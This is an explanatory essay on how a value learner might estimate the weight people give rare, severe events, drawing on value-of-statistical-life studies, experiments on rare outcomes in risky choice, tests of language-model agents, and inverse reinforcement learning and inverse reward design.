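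Errors in the death statistics have the opposite effect. If half of the variation in recorded fatality rates is random error, a simple regression will show only half of the true pay premium, and a VSL of $10 million will appear to be $5 million. Recording errors lowered the weight of the emergency in the same way. The Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which checks each US workplace death against several sources, is more accurate than older data that relied partly on voluntary reports from firms. The median US estimate is $11.1 million among those that use the census and $4.0 million among those that don't, and Viscusi thinks lower measurement error may explain part of the difference.

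Other reviews reach quite different figures. Mrozek and Taylor (2002), in *What Determines the Value of Life*, concluded that labour-market studies support only $1.5 million to $2.5 million in 1998 dollars after adjusting for what they considered best practice. Banzhaf combined several reviews, including theirs and Viscusi's, using weights he chose by judgement, and got an average of $8.0 million in 2019 dollars, with a 90% interval of $2.4 million to $14.0 million. That interval does not account for the possibility that workers misjudge the risks.

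### Asking people what they would pay

Surveys can cover people and dangers that wage studies miss. Banzhaf describes two designs. In contingent valuation, researchers describe one way of reducing a risk and ask what the respondent would pay for it. In a choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly among options that vary in risk and cost, and researchers infer the VSL from those choices.

For the contingent valuation study *Age, Health, and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (2002), Krupnick, Alberini and colleagues surveyed 930 people aged 40 to 75 in Hamilton, Ontario. A computer program explained the risks with pictures and sound, and tested whether respondents had understood them. It then asked what they would pay for a product that reduced their risk of dying over the next ten years. The answers implied a VSL of about 3.8 million Canadian dollars when the reduction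 was 1 in 1,000, but only 1.2 million when it was 5 in 1,000.

For risks this small, willingness to pay should be nearly proportional to the reduction, so the two values should be about the same. But respondents would pay only about 1.6 times as much for a reduction five times as large. This insensitivity is a serious problem for a value learner, because the weight it infers for a death will depend on which reduction the researcher asked about, and smaller reductions will produce larger weights. Respondents did offer more for the larger reduction, which suggests that they were not simply naming a sum that sounded reasonable.

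Respondents also know that they won't have to pay. Banzhaf prefers revealed preferences, other things equal, because what people say they would do doesn't always match what they do. In the studies that Kochi and colleagues combined, surveys gave an average of $2.8 million and wage studies $9.6 million, in the paper's original dollars, although hypothetical payment might be expected to make survey values too high. The surveys and wage studies covered different people and different risks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of hypothetical payment. It does show that estimates based on what people say needn't be higher than those based on what they do.

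Selective publication affects surveys too, perhaps more severely. Masterman and Viscusi attribute about 90% of the mean published survey value to it. If that is right, correcting for it would reduce a published average of $10 million to $1 million. There is reason to be cautious about the 90% figure, because Viscusi's correction for wage studies fell from 99% to 32% once he adjusted for other differences among the estimates.

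For children, there may be little alternative to surveys. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission explained in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) that children have no wages or money of their own and may not understand questions about risk. Because the event is absent from the behavioural data, researchers have surveyed adults instead, such as parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida. On the basis of such surveys, the Commission decided that some of its analyses should value a reduction in risk to people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or about $26 million per statistical life.

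The Commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026. In the Federal Register (2026), it objected that the evidence came from a few surveys of unrepresentative groups, that some of the differences between children and adults were not statistically significant, and that the surveys concerned illnesses rather than dangerous products. It also objected to a value that would halve on a person's 18th birthday. These are fair criticisms of the doubling. But the Commission has returned to a single value for all ages, which has no better evidence behind it for children because wage studies don't include them.

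### The values US agencies use

The Department of Transportation (DOT) values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose latest values took effect in March 2026. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012, and DOT has since raised it to account for changes in prices and real incomes. Banzhaf reports that DOT started from 15 wage studies and set six aside, partly because it considered some of their estimates implausibly high.

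EPA recommends a value of a statistical life of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of each analysis. Banzhaf puts the updated value at $11.2 million in 2019 dollars. The estimate comes from 21 wage studies and five surveys, and the newest of the 26 dates from 1991. EPA applies the same figure to everyone, whatever their age or income.

In January 2026, however, EPA announced in a rule on gas turbine emissions that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency's reason was that the dollar figures had suggested more certainty than the evidence supported. EPA will still estimate the reductions in emissions, and its page of 26 January 2026 still recommends the $7.4 million figure for analyses that do value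 lower risks of death.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA has published ranges of uncertainty for decades, and that the costs to industry, which EPA still states in dollars, are uncertain too. EPA answered in a statement to Carrier Management (2026) that it can consider and value health without expressing it in money. Mondaq adds that the Clean Air Act generally requires EPA to set limits without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits, so the change may affect the rules less than the headlines suggested. Still, the dollar totals now include industry's costs but not the avoided deaths from these pollutants. Leaving those deaths out is much the same mistake as dropping a strong predictor from an analysis because its weight cannot be estimated precisely.

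### A small risk to many people and the death of one

EPA's page warns that the VSL is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. A simple model shows why. Suppose a worker gets a value of u(y) from being alive with income y, and a value of zero from being dead. For a small added risk, the extra pay per unit of risk that leaves her no worse off is

VSL = u(y) / u′(y)

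Here u′(y) is the value to her of one more dollar. The numerator is what she would lose by dying, which is close to the significance of her death as defined earlier. The denominator depends on how much she needs money.

For illustration, give her an income of $50,000 and let u(y) be 200 + ln(y/50,000). An extra dollar is then worth 1/50,000, and her VSL is 200 × 50,000, or $10 million. For a larger risk p, the extra pay z that she would need satisfies

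(1 − p) × (200 + ln(1 + z/50,000)) = 200

| Added risk of death | Extra pay she would need | Extra pay ÷ risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,010 | $10.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $11,100 | $11.1 million |
| 1 in 100 | $327,000 | $32.7 million |
| 1 in 10 | about $224 trillion | over $2,000 trillion |
| Certain death | no amount is enough | none |

The exact figures depend on the formula for u, but the required pay rises faster than the risk whenever each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last and money is worth nothing to her after death. A value learner that recorded $10 million as the weight of her death would predict that she would accept $11 million to die. But her job choices are consistent with both a VSL of $10 million and a refusal to give up her life for any sum. The prediction is mistaken because it applies a price for risks of 1 in 10,000 to certain death, which no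 job in the data involved.

The model also shows why a VSL is a poor way to compare people. Banzhaf reports that economists increasingly use a rule of thumb in which the VSL rises in proportion to income. Under this rule, someone who earns twice as much has twice the VSL, but that doesn't show that her life matters twice as much to her. She may only need each dollar less. The VSL also varies with age. One study that Banzhaf cites found a VSL of $4.6 million at age 18, $10.6 million at 46 and $6.9 million at 62, but few people would infer that an 18-year-old's death matters less than half as much as a 46-year-old's.

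Wages also leave out most of the loss a death causes other people. A worker may think of her children when she turns down a dangerous job, but the wage premium includes their loss only as far as she considers it. EPA notes that in many surveys people say they would pay more to reduce a risk when the reduction also protects others.

People are especially concerned for others when they know who is in danger. Suppose a government can either build a crash barrier that will prevent, on average, one death among 10,000 drivers, or rescue a miner who is trapped underground and will otherwise die. The driver is called a statistical life, because nobody can say which of the 10,000 would have died, while the miner is an identified life. Governments often spend far more on such a rescue than on the barrier.

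This is arguably a bias, because the driver who dies for lack of a barrier also has a name and a family. But without the barrier each driver faces only a small added risk of death, while the miner will die if nobody comes, and many people think this gives him a stronger claim. A VSL from wage data cannot settle this argument, since it measures only the extra pay workers accept for small risks to themselves. It is reasonable evidence for a decision about the barrier, where the risks are similar in size to those in the data, but it is very weak evidence of how much the miner's life is worth to him or his family.

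## Laboratory choices: when people neglect rare outcomes and when they over-recall them

Wage studies have to assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are. In a laboratory, researchers can set the odds and record everything a person sees before she chooses, which helps separate what she wants from what she knows. When people learn the odds from experience, they tend to choose as if rare outcomes hardly mattered, in large part because many of them have never seen the rare outcome.

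Psychologists distinguish two ways of learning the odds. In a decision from description, a person reads a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. In a decision from experience, she knows only what happened when she tried the options. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine. Parents who look up its side effects read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has seizures. Doctors can read the same figures, but nearly all the vaccinations they remember went smoothly. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure.

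### Six choices, described or experienced

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa three of six problems each. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that option. They could click as often as they liked at no cost, and then chose one option to play for real money, at 2 cents a point. Every percentage in the table therefore comes from 25 people. Where the table lists a probability for an option, the outcome is otherwise zero.

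| Option with the higher average payoff | Alternative | Chose it from description | Chose it from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4 (80%) | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| Win 4 (20%) | Win 3 (25%) | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | Lose 32 (10%) | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | Lose 4 (80%) | 28% | 56% |
| Win 32 (10%) | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| Win 32 (2.5%) | Win 3 (25%) | 64% | 12% |

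The two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every problem except the second. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. In all six problems, students who learned from experience chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than the other group did. In the first problem, for example, the rare outcome was winning nothing, and the students who learned from experience were much more willing to risk it.

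Bias in the experience group may explain only part of the gap, and the rest may come from students who read the odds and exaggerated the small probabilities. According to prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose between described gambles, people give small stated probabilities too much weight, which helps to explain why they buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

### How much of the gap is ignorance

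The students who clicked the buttons drew a median of only 15 outcomes per problem, or about seven per option. With seven draws, a student has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome with a 10% probability, and an 84% chance of never seeing one with a 2.5% probability. In the fifth problem, 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize of 32. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

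The students' choices depended heavily on how often they had seen the rare outcome. In the third problem, all 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than its true rate chose to risk it, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. The other 7 (54%) took the sure loss, close to the 64% who did so after reading the odds. In the fifth problem, only 1 of the 19 students who saw the prize too rarely chose to play for it, compared with 4 of the other 6. These groups are tiny, and the students who saw the rare outcome often enough had on average seen it too often, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much seeing it too rarely explains.

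A later meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in experiments where participants could sample before choosing. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained even when sampling error was practically absent, so ignorance of the odds does not fully explain it. The size of the gap also depended on the structure of the problem. The clearest signs that people weight experienced and described probabilities differently came from choices between a risky option and a safe one.

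Hertwig and colleagues propose recency as a second cause, meaning that people give more weight to what they saw last. A rare outcome is seldom among the last few draws, so recency would lead people to neglect it even after many draws. In their data, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half only 59%. Wulff and colleagues found recency only among people who could choose when to stop sampling. If students stop once the latest draws make one option look clearly better, those draws will predict their choices well even if they weigh every draw equally. Part of the apparent recency may therefore reflect when people stop rather than what they remember.

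### What a value learner would record

Suppose a value learner receives only the final choices in the third problem and assumes that everyone knew the odds. Most students who learned from experience preferred a 10% risk of losing 32 points to a certain loss of 3, so the learner will infer that losing 32 is less than ten times as bad as losing 3. The choices of the students who read the odds will lead it to infer that losing 32 is more than ten times as bad. All the students came from the same university and played for the same small sums, so a difference in values is unlikely to explain why the two groups chose differently.

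A student who has never seen the gamble lose 32 points will take it however much she would mind that loss, so her choice is no evidence of how much she minds. For many students, the learner has therefore recorded ignorance of a risk as a preference. The same error occurs in a wage study when workers overlook a danger.

A learner could avoid the error if it had data on what each person had seen. Hertwig and colleagues had a log of every draw, but ordinary behavioural data rarely include anything similar. A shop's records show that a customer bought a cheap space heater, but not whether she has ever heard of one starting a fire.

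The error can also go the other way. Suppose many people each draw 20 times from an option with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. About 98% of them will see no disaster and treat the option as safe. The other 2% will see at least one disaster in their 20 draws, which makes the danger look at least 50 times greater than it is. The average frequency across the whole group is correct, even though almost nobody's own draws reflect it. A learner with records from a typical person will underestimate how much that person minds the disaster, while one with records from an unlucky person may overestimate it.

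### Outcomes that people remember too well

A rare event that someone has lived through may be hard to forget, particularly if it was terrible or wonderful. Experimenters have studied extreme outcomes separately from rare ones by using gambles with two equally likely results. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found that people who learned about such gambles from experience took more risks for gains than for losses, the reverse of the usual pattern when people read the odds. People seem to be drawn to the large gain and put off by the large loss.

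Memory may be the reason. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, discuss an experiment by Madan and colleagues in which people repeatedly chose between doors. One door gave 40 points or nothing with equal probability, and another took away 40 points or nothing. When later asked which outcome of each door came to mind first, most people named the extreme one. They also thought that the loss of 40 had occurred more often than the equally frequent zero. The effect on choices was modest in this version, where people took the gamble 45% of the time for gains and 35% for losses. In a second version, the experimenters added 40 points to every outcome so that nobody could lose, and people took the gamble 55% of the time with the better pair of doors and 14% with the worse.

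Lieder and colleagues also asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, from headaches to murder, and analysed the answers of the 78 who passed their attention checks. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Their average estimate was about 160 times the true figure for murder, 36 times for fatal accidents and 10 times for suicide, but only about half the true figure for moving home. Extreme events were also usually rarer, however, and people tend to overestimate small frequencies in general, so the survey cannot separate the effect of extremity from that of rarity. The experiment with the doors avoids this problem because its extreme and moderate outcomes were equally common.

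### Rare and extreme together

Life-defining events are both rare and extreme, so the two tendencies should have opposite effects. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested the combination on 250 students in Canada. An outcome counted as extreme if it was the best or worst a student saw in the experiment. Each student made 288 choices between a gamble and a sure amount with the same average payoff, and after every choice saw what both options had paid. In one group the rare outcome was also extreme, and in the other it was zero. The percentages cover the second half of the session.

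| Rare outcome (10%) | Usual outcome (90%) | Sure alternative | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 40 | 0 | Lose 4 | 79% |
| 0 | Win 40 | Win 36 | 91% |
| Win 40 | 0 | Win 4 | 24% |
| 0 | Lose 40 | Lose 36 | 7% |

In the first two rows, the gamble usually pays 4 points more than the sure amount and occasionally 36 points less. In the last two rows, it usually pays 4 points less and occasionally 36 points more. In all four rows, most students chose the option that pays more when the rare outcome does not occur. The share who did so was lower when the rare outcome was extreme, by 12 percentage points for bad outcomes and 18 for good ones. Extreme outcomes therefore weakened the neglect of rare outcomes but did not come close to reversing it.

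By the second half of the session the students had seen the rare outcomes repeatedly, so they knew these outcomes could occur. A simple explanation for the neglect is that people recall only a few past outcomes each time they choose. If they recall three at random, an outcome that occurs 10% of the time will be missing from the three 73% of the time. Mason and colleagues found that a model based on three recalled outcomes fitted the choices best, and that it matched the pattern better when extreme outcomes were slightly more likely to be recalled.

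This limits the advice of Beshears and colleagues to give more weight to choices people make after long experience. Practice teaches people about fees they pay every month, but it seems to teach them much less about an outcome that occurs one time in ten, and most emergencies are far rarer than that.

In another experiment, rats risked something closer to a disaster than losing 40 points. Twenty rats could poke their noses into any of four holes to earn sugar pellets, but risked time-outs during which they could earn nothing. Two of the holes had a less than 1% chance of causing a 240-second time-out. Time-outs at the other two never exceeded 15 seconds, but usually lasted 6 or 12 seconds instead of 3 or 9. Over 41 sessions, 13 of the rats almost entirely avoided the holes with the 240-second time-out and accepted the longer usual time-outs. They made less effort to reach an equally rare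 jackpot of 80 pellets.

Some of this avoidance may have been habit, because the experimenters had put the two safer options in the holes each rat already preferred. Changes within a session are better evidence. After a 240-second time-out, the rats became slightly more likely to avoid that risk, but a jackpot had no clear effect. Unlike many of the students in Haifa, every rat had experienced both extreme outcomes at least four times during training.

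Whether people give an outcome too much or too little weight depends on how they learn about it and on how rare and extreme it is. People who read the odds tend to give a rare outcome too much weight, while people who sample for themselves and stop early mostly give it too little. Much of this neglect persists even after long experience with feedback, although less of it does when the outcome is the best or worst they have met. People also give extreme outcomes too much weight in their choices when those outcomes are common, as in the fifty-fifty gambles. They overestimate the frequency of dramatic deaths that they know about mainly from others' accounts. A parent's stroke or a child's accident is far rarer and more serious than anything in the experiments with people, and relatives may know of it from a leaflet, the news or a single terrible memory. The experiments don't show whether relatives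 will give such an event too much or too little weight in their choices.

### Utility-weighted sampling

Lieder and colleagues argue that remembering extreme outcomes too well can be a sensible use of limited time. Suppose a person evaluates an action by imagining some of its outcomes and averaging them. Let p(o) be the probability of outcome o, and u(o) its utility, meaning how much better or worse it is for her than not acting. The quantity she needs is the expected utility:

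E[u] = Σ p(o) × u(o)

The obvious way to estimate a choice's expected utility is to imagine each outcome as often as it really occurs, which is correct on average but works badly for rare disasters. Lieder and colleagues consider a choice such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, with a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster whose utility is −1 billion and all other utilities between −1 and 1. The expected utility is about −1,000, so a person should refuse. But the chance that n imagined outcomes all miss the disaster is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, so a person would have to imagine about 693,000 outcomes to have an even chance of including it. Someone who imagined ten would almost always ride without a helmet.

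Importance sampling is a statistical method that draws some outcomes more often than they occur, then corrects the average for having done so. If the method draws outcome o with probability q(o), each draw gets the weight p(o)/q(o), and the estimate is the weighted average of the utilities. The variance of this estimate, which measures how much it changes from one set of draws to another, is approximately

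(1/s) × Σ p(o)² × (u(o) − E[u])² / q(o)

where s is the number of draws. The best q makes this as small as possible while its probabilities still add up to 1. Increasing q(o) slightly reduces the variance at a rate proportional to p(o)² × (u(o) − E[u])² / q(o)². If that rate were higher for one outcome than for another, moving some probability from the second to the first would help. At the best q the rates must therefore be equal, and taking square roots gives

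q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − E[u]|

The rule draws an outcome more often the more probable it is and the further its utility lies from the average. Minimising the variance of the weighted average does not quite minimise its expected squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. The weighted average is biased when draws are few, but the squared bias shrinks faster than the variance as draws increase. The argument for the rule is therefore weakest for the very small samples that people are thought to use.

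For example, an action with a 1% chance of a disaster worth −1,000 and a 99% chance of a minor benefit worth 1 has an expected utility of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. The rule gives 0.01 × 990.99 for the disaster and 0.99 × 10.01 for the benefit. Both equal 9.91, so each outcome should make up half of the draws, as is always the case with only two outcomes. Each disaster drawn then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each benefit has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The table shows some of the estimates that ten draws can produce.

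| Disasters in ten draws | Chance, plain sampling | Estimate, plain sampling | Chance, weighted rule | Estimate, weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 9.1% | −99.1 | 1.0% | −0.1 |
| 4 | under 0.001% | −399.4 | 20.5% | −5.7 |
| 5 | under 0.001% | −499.5 | 24.6% | −9.0 |
| 6 | under 0.001% | −599.6 | 20.5% | −13.9 |

With plain sampling, the person overlooks the disaster nine times out of ten and accepts. When she does think of it, her estimate is at least eleven times too pessimistic. With the weighted rule, a single imagined disaster makes the estimate negative, so she wrongly accepts only about once in a thousand times. Her estimates average −12.7, somewhat below the true value, but this bias doesn't harm her decision.

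The exact rule is circular because it uses E[u], the quantity the person is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people replace E[u] with the average utility of earlier outcomes in similar situations, or with zero if they have no such experience. They call the result utility-weighted sampling. With zero as the substitute, q(o) is proportional to p(o) × |u(o)|, and a single draw produces the one-in-a-million disaster at least 99.85% of the time.

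They propose that memory does this automatically, since an experience leaves a stronger trace the further its utility is from what the person expected. A gambler may have lost a dollar more than a thousand times, but the one time she won $1,000 can come to mind almost as easily as all those losses together. An outcome she has never experienced leaves no trace, and the trace of one from long ago may have faded. Under this theory, people can therefore neglect rare outcomes that they haven't experienced or have forgotten, and also over-recall extreme ones that they remember.

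The evidence for the model is encouraging but mixed. Versions fitted separately to described and experienced choices correctly predicted the direction of the description-experience gap in 95% of the problems from a public forecasting competition. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that the competition's best models predicted people's choices somewhat more accurately. The estimated number of imagined outcomes also ranged from 1 to 10 across data sets, and in one case the model fitted best when it treated 64% of choices as random.

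### Borrowing the rule for value learning

Drawing an event more often is different from valuing it more, so the rule does not carry over to a value learner that underweights rare events. In the example, the disaster turns up 50 times as often in the draws as in reality, and the correction then makes each drawn disaster count 1/99 as much as each drawn benefit. The disaster's utility stays at −1,000 throughout. Without the correction, five disasters and five benefits would average −499.5, and the action would look about 55 times worse than it is. The multiplier in the opening example, by contrast, did change the estimated weight of an emergency.

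The rule also requires as input the utilities that a value learner is trying to find. Lieder and colleagues' substitute for E[u] doesn't help, because the learner still needs u(o) for the disaster itself. Suppose it has wrongly estimated that utility at −50 instead of −1,000, perhaps because of regularisation or because people in its data did not know about the risk. It will then calculate an expected utility of 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 and recommend the action. More draws will only bring its estimate closer to 0.49.

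A rough guess at the utilities may still be enough to choose which cases to examine, because with enough draws the correction removes the effect of a poorly chosen q. An assistant that already knew how much its user feared a house fire could use the rule to remember fires when planning, but it would need other evidence to learn how much she feared one.

### Language model agents in the same experiments

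People's records contain few rare events, so a researcher might hope to fill the gaps with simulated people. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) tested whether two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, learn from repeated choices as people do. Each model and 110 human participants made 100 choices between two options and saw both options' payoffs after each choice. Some simulated participants received the history as an ordinary conversation, while others received a full list of past results with every question.

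In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky one gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. The risky option lost 0.1 points on average, but people chose it 71% of the time and the models between 74% and 90%, depending on the model and the format of the history. A second task reversed the signs, so the risky option usually lost 1 point, occasionally gained 10, and gained 0.1 on average. People chose it 28% of the time. The Gemini versions chose it less often (14% and 16%), and the GPT versions more often (33% and 49%). On average, people and models both neglected the rare outcome, and the models neglected it more strongly in six of the eight comparisons.

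The models and people responded quite differently to the rare outcome. The models mostly chose whichever option had just paid more, a rule that matched between 78% and 91% of their choices on average, compared with 67% of people's. After a loss of 10, the models avoided the risky option on the next choice, but the loss had almost no effect on the choice after that, even when they had the full history.

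A rare outcome's influence on people's choices fell to its lowest point three choices after it occurred, then rose again for a while, as if they expected it to return. Surprise also made them switch options, sometimes in the wrong direction. People who had just chosen the safe option moved to the risky one 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10, but only 48% of the time after seeing it win 1.

Both models date from 2024, and Horowitz and Plonsky expect researchers will need to repeat the test as models change. A researcher who looked only at average choices could easily have accepted these two models' simulated records as a substitute for human ones. The simulated records would have been least accurate just after a rare event, when human records are scarcest.

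## Reward learning: situations a learner has seldom or never observed

When a value learner has no records of an event, it has to estimate how much the event matters from what people do in other situations. Computer scientists have studied this problem mostly with robots and simulated agents, which act in a sequence of steps, and each action affects which situation, or state, comes next. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to collect as much reward as possible, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention self-driving vehicles as one use, since even a cooperative driver may find it very hard to describe her goals.

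Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, only changes the scale on which reward is measured. A reward function that is equal everywhere fits any behaviour, because it gives no reason to prefer one action to another. The ambiguity does harm when two reward functions predict the same behaviour in the recorded situations but different behaviour elsewhere.

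A theorem by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, which Amin and Singh restate, gives the exact condition for a reward function to fit someone who always acts optimally. For every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state. P_π gives the probability of moving between each pair of states when the person behaves as usual, and P_a gives it when she takes action a instead. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward she can expect from each state if she carries on as usual. The condition requires that, in every state, her usual action leads to at least as good a future as any alternative.

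### Three states

Suppose a walker leaves home and crosses a river by either a bridge or a ford. She always takes the bridge, so the ford is an unvisited state. The learner is given the rewards of home (0) and the bridge (1), and has to infer the ford's reward, x. If both crossings lead straight back home, everything after the crossing is the same, so the condition reduces to x ≤ 1. The table shows how this limit changes with the circumstances, using a discount factor of 0.9. The numbers are illustrative.

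| Circumstances | What the record implies about the ford |
|---|---|
| Both crossings lead home, and she always picks the better one | x is at most 1 |
| Anyone who enters the ford stays there for ever | x is at most 0.53 |
| Both lead home, and she follows the logit choice model for 1,000 crossings | x is probably below −4.8 |
| A fence blocks the ford | nothing |

In the third row, any higher value would make 1,000 consecutive bridge choices less than 5% likely. But no row gives a lower limit. In the logit case, 1,000 consecutive bridge choices have a 98% chance if the ford is worth −10 and nearly a 100% chance if it is worth −10 million. The walker's record can show that she would rather avoid the ford, but not whether she thinks crossing it would mean wet feet or drowning.

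Of the four cases, the fence is the closest to most emergencies. People whose houses have never caught fire haven't chosen against a fire. A learner that assumes people avoided every state missing from their data would correctly infer that they dislike fires, but it would also infer that they dislike good things they have never had the chance to choose.

Observing the walker in new circumstances can supply the missing limit. If a flood closed the bridge and the walker waded through the ford instead of staying at home, x would have to be at least 0. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely can identify the reward function, apart from its units, from a small number of such experiments. Researchers can make some of these changes, such as closing a footbridge, but they can't start house fires to learn what people would save.

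Noisy choices leave rewards undetermined in a different way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider rewards that depend on both the state and the action. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n values remain free even if the observer knows the probabilities perfectly. The paper shows that watching the same person in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor, can determine these values up to a constant. But its observer learns the probabilities by seeing every state an unlimited number of times, which is impossible with a rare event.

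### Separating values from mistakes

All of these results assume that people act optimally, apart from random errors. People also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming anything about those mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, ignorance and bias. The observer sees only the behaviour, and for every possible reward function some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

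A father who drives his feverish daughter to hospital at night may want her to recover and be acting sensibly. He may instead want her to suffer but always act against his own goals, or he may want nothing and drive there out of habit. With a suitable planner, meaning a model of how he turns goals into actions, each explanation predicts everything he will ever do, so no further records of his behaviour could show which explanation is correct.

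Choosing the simplest account does not settle which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function. Running the planner on the reward function always gives the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A planner that ignores the reward function and just outputs the behaviour adds only a few lines of code, so the "pure habit" account is about as simple as any account can be. Reversing the signs of both the sensible planner and its reward function also takes very little code, so the account with a cruel father is about as simple as the one with a loving father.

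The sensible account is probably more complex than the habit account, because it has to describe the father's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and this influence seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible account is more complex. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived language can make any chosen pair the shortest.

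Nobody seriously believes in the cruel father. People largely agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" they did not learn from behaviour. A few such assumptions may be enough for a machine too. One is the logit choice model, which rules out the cruel father by assuming that people choose better options more often. But it also treats every systematic mistake as a preference, which is a problem in less absurd cases. If a man stands still while his neighbour's house burns, he may have panicked, but the model would take his inaction as evidence that he doesn't care.

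### A robot that has never seen lava

A designer can avoid inferring values from behaviour by writing the reward function herself, but she may forget about rare situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map contains only those terrains, so her reward function doesn't penalise lava. A robot that maximises this function may drive through any lava it later encounters.

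They propose that the robot should treat the written reward function only as evidence of what the engineer wants on the training map. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote for the terrains and w the weights she really has in mind. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each terrain on the robot's training routes when it follows w̃. They assume that she is more likely to write w̃ the better those routes are by her real standards, with a probability proportional to exp(β w·φ̃). The number β says how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives

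P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the reward functions she could have written. No route on the training map crosses lava, so the amount of lava is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). The weight on lava therefore has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading the reward function doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

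The learner in the opening example was in the same position when it had no emergencies on record, and it gave them a weight of zero, the centre of its prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the whole range of possible weights instead. Their robot draws a set of weights from the posterior, works out how badly each route could turn out under any of them, and takes the route with the best worst case:

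route = argmax over routes ξ of [ min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ) ]

Suppose each dirt square subtracts 1 point and the sampled weights for lava are −5, 0 and 5. A short route crosses three dirt squares and one lava square, and a detour crosses seven dirt squares. On average the short route scores −3 and the detour −7, so a robot that maximised expected reward would cross the lava. In the worst case the short route scores −8, so a cautious robot that maximised worst-case reward would take the detour. If the samples were −1, 0 and 1, the worst case would be −4, and the cautious robot would cross the lava too. Its caution depends on how wide a prior someone gave it, just as the estimated weight of an emergency did.

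Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate signal for each terrain, including lava, the method reliably kept it off the lava. A harder version replaced these signals with 50 sensor readings, none of which identified lava. The engineer's reward function gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The cautious robot still did much better than the literal one when the reward function used the raw readings. Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was quite likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

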